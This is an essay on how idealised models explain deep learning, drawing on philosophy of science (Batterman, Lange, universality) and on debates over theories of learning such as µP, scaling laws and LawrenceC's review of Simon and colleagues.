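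A theorist who explains a training run by gradient flow, which takes infinitely small steps, is in effect claiming that step size makes no difference. Take the loss ½sx² and a learning rate η of 0.02. At a sharpness s of 10, one step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.80, and gradient flow over the same time multiplies it by 0.82. At a sharpness of 105, the step multiplies x by −1.1, while gradient flow multiplies it by 0.12. Ignoring step size is therefore nearly harmless early in a typical run, but the explanation fails once the sharpness passes 2/η, which is 100 here.

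*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* argues against justifying idealisations one at a time in this way, because a model may distort so much at once that nobody can separate the harmless distortions from the explanatory parts.

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, offer a way round this. On their view, a caricature explains a pattern if we can show why the details that distinguish the real systems are irrelevant to it. Their approach draws on the physics of critical points. Below its critical temperature, a fluid can be partly liquid and partly vapour. As the fluid nears that temperature, the difference in density between the two shrinks in proportion to the remaining temperature gap raised to a power β. Batterman gives a β of 0.35 for both carbon dioxide and xenon. The magnetisation of a three-dimensional Ising magnet, a lattice of spins that point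 up or down, follows a power law with nearly the same exponent, 0.315.

Physicists explain the agreement by repeatedly simplifying the system. They divide the lattice into blocks of, say, nine spins, replace each block with one spin that points the way the majority did, and shrink the result to the old spacing. As they repeat these steps, most of the microscopic detail disappears, and very different systems approach the same fixed point, a state that the procedure leaves unchanged. These systems form a universality class. A system's class depends only on its symmetry and number of dimensions.

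Only an infinite system at its critical point reaches the fixed point. Batterman argues that the infinite system is still informative about a real one, because a large, nearly critical system starts close to it and behaves similarly under the procedure. Researchers who use infinite-width limits hope that infinite networks are informative about real ones in the same way, although, by Norton's distinction, a limit of formulas need not describe an infinite object.

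Gaussian universality has a similar explanation. Suppose we take a random quantity with mean 0 and variance 1, add an independent copy, and divide the sum by √2. The mean and variance stay the same. The skewness, which measures lopsidedness, shrinks by a factor of √2, and the excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are compared with a bell curve, halves. For a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, suitably rescaled, the skewness starts at 2.67 and the excess kurtosis at 5.1. After ten rounds, which combine 1,024 tosses, they are 0.08 and 0.005. Repeated rounds bring the distribution closer to the bell curve, which is the fixed point. The variance still matters because every round preserves it, but the coin's other details fade.

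Batterman and Rice ask for this kind of account, and a more elaborate version of it can justify replacing images with Gaussian vectors in linear regression. It also shows that the replacement fails when the label is the product of three coordinates, because averaging removes the relevant information.

A commenter under *Quick Paper Review* makes a similar distinction for materials. Behaving like a gas is a very general property, whereas fracture strength can depend on the particular sample. The commenter suspects that properties of deep networks lie on a spectrum between the two.

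Mean-field theory, an older solvable model of magnets that neglects fluctuations, correctly predicts a power law but gives the wrong exponent, a β of ½. Deriving a power law for a network's test loss is therefore not enough to show that the derivation describes the same kind of system as the network.

### Does a linear network explain a nonlinear one?

The deep linear network learns strong modes before weak ones, and Lampinen and Ganguli found similar stages in networks of leaky ReLUs. The accounts disagree most clearly about whether the linear model, which nobody has corrected, explains those stages.

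Hempel and Oppenheim would have to answer no, because the derivation assumes that the hidden layer contains no nonlinear functions, which is not true of the real network.

McMullin's test gives a more interesting answer. For tanh neurons there is a natural correction:

tanh z = z − z³/3 + …

For small z, tanh(z) is approximately z − z³/3. At z = 0.1, the linear term alone is only 0.3% too large, so a tanh network with small weights is almost linear. At z = 2, the cubic correction changes the estimate from 2 to −0.67, while the true value is 0.96. The linear model is therefore a justified approximation early in training, before the weights have grown. A leaky ReLU has no such series around zero because its slope changes abruptly there. Making the weights smaller does not make the neuron any more linear, so the linear model's success with leaky ReLUs needs another explanation.

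The result of Strevens's test depends on which effect one wants to explain. In these experiments, the nonlinear functions made little difference to the order of learning but changed when overfitting began, so the same uncorrected model could explain the order of learning but not the timing of overfitting.

Batterman and Rice would ask why the nonlinearity is irrelevant to the order, but nobody has a general demonstration like the one for coin tosses. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, which defends their view, argues that without such a demonstration we can use a caricature to investigate or predict a system but not to explain it, because we can't tell whether the match is just a helpful coincidence.

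The title refers to the philosopher Marc Lange, who replied to Batterman and Rice in 2015. He thought they demanded too much, since an explanation can be valid even if it raises a further question that it doesn't answer. He also pointed out that belonging to the same universality class is itself a feature the model and the real system share, so their account reduces to the view they reject, that a model explains through shared features. And if shared membership were enough, the real system would explain the simplified model just as well as the model explains the real system.

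The defence's reply to the last objection is that Batterman and Rice explain a pattern across many systems, so neither the caricature nor the real system has to explain the other. Batterman grants that a good caricature shares the important features of its target, but he insists that the theorist still has to show why those features are the important ones.

On Lange's view, the linear network can explain the stages if we can name the shared feature responsible for them. One plausible candidate is that each layer's weights drive the growth of the other's, since the staggered learning disappears when the hidden layer is removed from the linear model. This seems enough to explain the order of learning provisionally, but not to predict which nonlinear networks will not follow this pattern.

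In *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models*, Spagnesi considers how to exclude models that are right by luck, such as an unreliable astrological model that happens to give true explanations. He answers that a genuine scientific model yields true information about what depends on what, and that scientists use it as a standard for systematic comparison. For example, departures from the ideal gas law reveal the size and attraction of molecules. Lampinen and Ganguli used the linear network similarly. The nonlinear networks departed from it by overfitting early, which prompted the researchers' explanation in terms of shared weights. On Spagnesi's account, a failure of the model can add to our understanding.

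### Alchemy, proof and calculation

Machine-learning researchers have had their own dispute about standards. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting a prize at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for his earlier work with Benjamin Recht on random features. He accepted that the methods worked, as alchemists had also produced useful things, but he objected to relying on tricks that nobody understood and asked for more simple experiments and simple theorems. Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research, replied that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers had built telescopes and steam engines before anyone had a full theory of them, and that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for years partly because the theory was missing.

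Simon and colleagues also cite the steam engine, but they emphasise that it motivated thermodynamics, which explained much more than the efficiency of engines. LeCun's history shows that engineers can make progress without a theory, but not that a theory would be useless to them.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three meanings of rigour. Conceptual rigour is clarity about terms, epistemic rigour is the careful establishment of scientific knowledge, and operational rigour is reliable performance in use. Nguyen argues that operational rigour dominates modern deep learning. In these terms, Rahimi was asking for epistemic rigour, and LeCun was defending a field that had advanced without much of it.

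Nguyen also distinguishes confirmatory research, in which researchers test a prediction, from exploratory research, in which they start with a reproducible system and look for something new. He says that most successful results in AI are exploratory, and that the regularities they reveal usually hold only in closely related settings. He contrasts them with gravity, which works the same way on an object on Earth as on the Moon. Even a reproducible result may not support the general conclusion researchers draw from it, because rankings of algorithms often change with the experimental set-up.

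Epistemic rigour does not require proof. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case. Dziugaite and Roy proved a bound on the test error of a real, though randomised, network, but the bound is loose. The formula for the test error of kernel regression is much more accurate, but it relies on an assumption that is false for realistic data.

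Proof is most valuable for ruling things out. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that no way of shrinking the class of classifiers would rescue uniform convergence in their example, which no number of experiments could have established. When a calculation uses an unproved approximation, somebody has to find out where the approximation holds. In the debate on singular learning theory under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a defender of the theory said only experiments can settle that question. The critic disagreed, and suggested estimating the omitted terms or working out some cases exactly. The small linear network supports the critic, because we can use its exact solution to find where the expansion in powers of 1/n fails, without training a network.

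### Prediction or retrodiction

In *Quick Paper Review* (April 2026), LawrenceC criticises Simon and colleagues on different grounds. He thinks they argue better for the existence of some theory than for its breadth or usefulness. In his view, learning mechanics has so far been used mainly to produce more learning mechanics that derives effects experimenters had already found.

Retrodiction can be valuable. People still regard Newton's derivation of Kepler's law as a triumph, even though the law was already known. The strength of a retrodiction as evidence depends on whether the known result helped to determine the theory. Matching a measured exponent is weak evidence if the theorist can choose the dimension of the data or the frequency of skills to fit it, but an old result can be a severe test of a theory that has no such freedom.

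Sorting the main cases by date gives a mixed picture:

| Case | Which came first | Further test of the theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow learning of random labels | Measurement (2016), then the linear-network account (2018) | None in the same experiments |
| Double descent | Measurement (2018), then an exact formula for regression (2019) | Removing weak directions from images removed the effect during training (2021) |
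| Neural collapse | Measurement (2020), then the solvable model (2021) | The model leaves test error open |
| Edge of stability | Measurement (2021), then self-stabilisation (2022) | Central flows predicted the size of the swings (2024) |
| Grokking | Measurement (2022), then rival accounts | Removing five frequencies destroyed performance (2023) |
| Test error of kernel regression | Formula (2001), then comparison with ReLU networks (2021) | Predictions from image statistics (2025) |
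| µP | Theory (2021), then tests on large networks (2022) | The best learning rate carried over, faster than the theory explained |
| Scaling exponents for text | Power laws (by 2020), then a derived exponent (2026) | The exponent matched fairly well, with some inputs from trained networks |

LawrenceC's charge is accurate for most of the effects that made deep learning seem mysterious. However, several explanations that began as retrodictions later produced claims that experiments could have refuted. The two clearest cases in which theory came first are also limited. The kernel formula describes a model that does not learn features, and µP concerns training rather than generalisation.

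Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, proposes to make such tests routine. He describes a split between engineers who pursue benchmark scores and theorists who prove results about idealised systems without predicting what anyone should observe in real ones, a problem he calls a "transfer gap". He argues that theorists should derive a signature from each idea, a pattern that ought to appear in modern networks, and then design an experiment to detect it.

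One of his examples is the frozen kernel. If the idea carries over to real networks, a network should follow its linearised version early in training, more closely the wider it is, and then depart from it as features change. Lee and colleagues tested this in 2019, a year after Jacot's proof, and found that the two did agree early in training.

Another example concerns a classifier's margin, which measures how far the training examples lie from the decision boundary. Suppose an example with margin m contributes e^(−m) to the loss. If two examples have margins of 1 and 2, the closer one contributes 2.7 times as much. If training makes all the weights of a linear classifier ten times as large, the margins become 10 and 20, and the closer example contributes 22,000 times as much. Almost the whole gradient now comes from the closest examples and pushes the boundary away from them. The signature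 of this process is that the smallest margin, divided by the appropriate measure of the weights' size, keeps growing after training error reaches zero. Lyu and Li reported such growth in 2020 in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Diaz-Rodriguez lists Saxe and colleagues' deep linear network as an example of idealised theory. This is a little unfair, because they derived a learning time for every mode and compared the learning curves with those of a tanh network. The proposal is also weak because it accepts coarse patterns, such as a quantity that usually increases, and rival theories often predict the same pattern. Choosing between them requires a numerical prediction on which they differ, or an intervention for which they predict different results.

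### Usefulness, and a partial change of mind

Simon and colleagues include usefulness among their requirements for a theory, although a theory can explain something without helping engineers. They want theory to greatly reduce the tuning of training settings, help people design data sets and support work on AI safety. They cite as evidence of progress the transfer of settings from small to large models, some optimisers, and scaling laws that guide how to allocate computation. The scaling laws are doubtful evidence of progress in theory, because researchers found them by measurement.

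LawrenceC says academic learning mechanics has a poor practical record, with µP as the notable exception. The engineers he spoke to had not found the field useful for language models. He contrasts it with toy models of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. These models use much simpler mathematics, and they led to network-inspection tools that at least one leading AI company uses in production. This is a good argument against equating sophistication with progress, but not against idealised models, since the toy models are idealised too.

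*Quick Paper Review* summarises how Simon and colleagues reply to several objections they anticipate. One objection is that decades of theory have failed. They reply that deep learning's success is recent and that little effort has gone into explaining it compared with other sciences. This explains why there is no theory yet, but it is not evidence that one is coming. Another objection is that theory is far from explaining language models. They reply that local theories may explain parts of these models' behaviour and supply useful concepts. This reply is better supported, because µP and the derived exponent for text both concern language models.

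Others object that a low-level theory can't capture the high-level behaviour people care about. Simon and colleagues compare their theory, learning mechanics, to physics, the study of circuits inside trained networks to biology, and the evaluation of behaviour to psychology. LawrenceC accepts the comparison but concludes that even a completely successful learning mechanics would fall short of a scientific theory of deep learning, because it is not meant to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned. This is partly a disagreement about the paper's title, since Simon and colleagues themselves say that the theory should not describe everything.

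The last objection is that AI systems will soon do the research themselves. Simon and colleagues reply that the same objection would apply to all human work, that theory is already useful, and that understanding training may help people oversee more capable systems. LawrenceC finds this their weakest answer, largely because he doubts that current theory is as useful as they say.

A few days later he partly changed his mind in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had credited µP to one brilliant person, Greg Yang. He then reread the literature and found that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain about how signals travel through a network with random weights.

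A simple case illustrates the Google Brain work that Yang built on. In a very wide ReLU network, the inputs to a layer's neurons have a Gaussian distribution with variance q. The ReLU sets the negative half to zero, so the average square of the outputs is q/2. If each layer has n neurons and the weights have variance c/n, the next layer's inputs have variance cq/2. The variance stays constant across layers only if c = 2. Over 100 layers, it grows about 14,000-fold with c = 2.2 and shrinks to about 1/38,000 of its original value with c = 1.8. Engineers already used rules like this to set starting weights, but the Google Brain researchers turned them into a theory of how the signal changes from layer to layer. Yang's theorems include some of their results as special cases and extend the analysis to training.

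LawrenceC concluded that at least one tradition in deep learning theory has built on its own results and made falsifiable predictions that held up in practice. He now recommends it to mathematically inclined students. Such a tradition is a better reason for optimism than an isolated success, because it is more likely to produce another useful result.

He still thinks nobody has established a theory of why gradient descent on overparameterised networks generalises, why particular architectures work or which features a network will learn. He agreed with a commenter that µP seemed to have little bearing on AI safety. He added that µP weakens the case for dismissing theory as having no successes, though the lack of other successes supports the sceptics.
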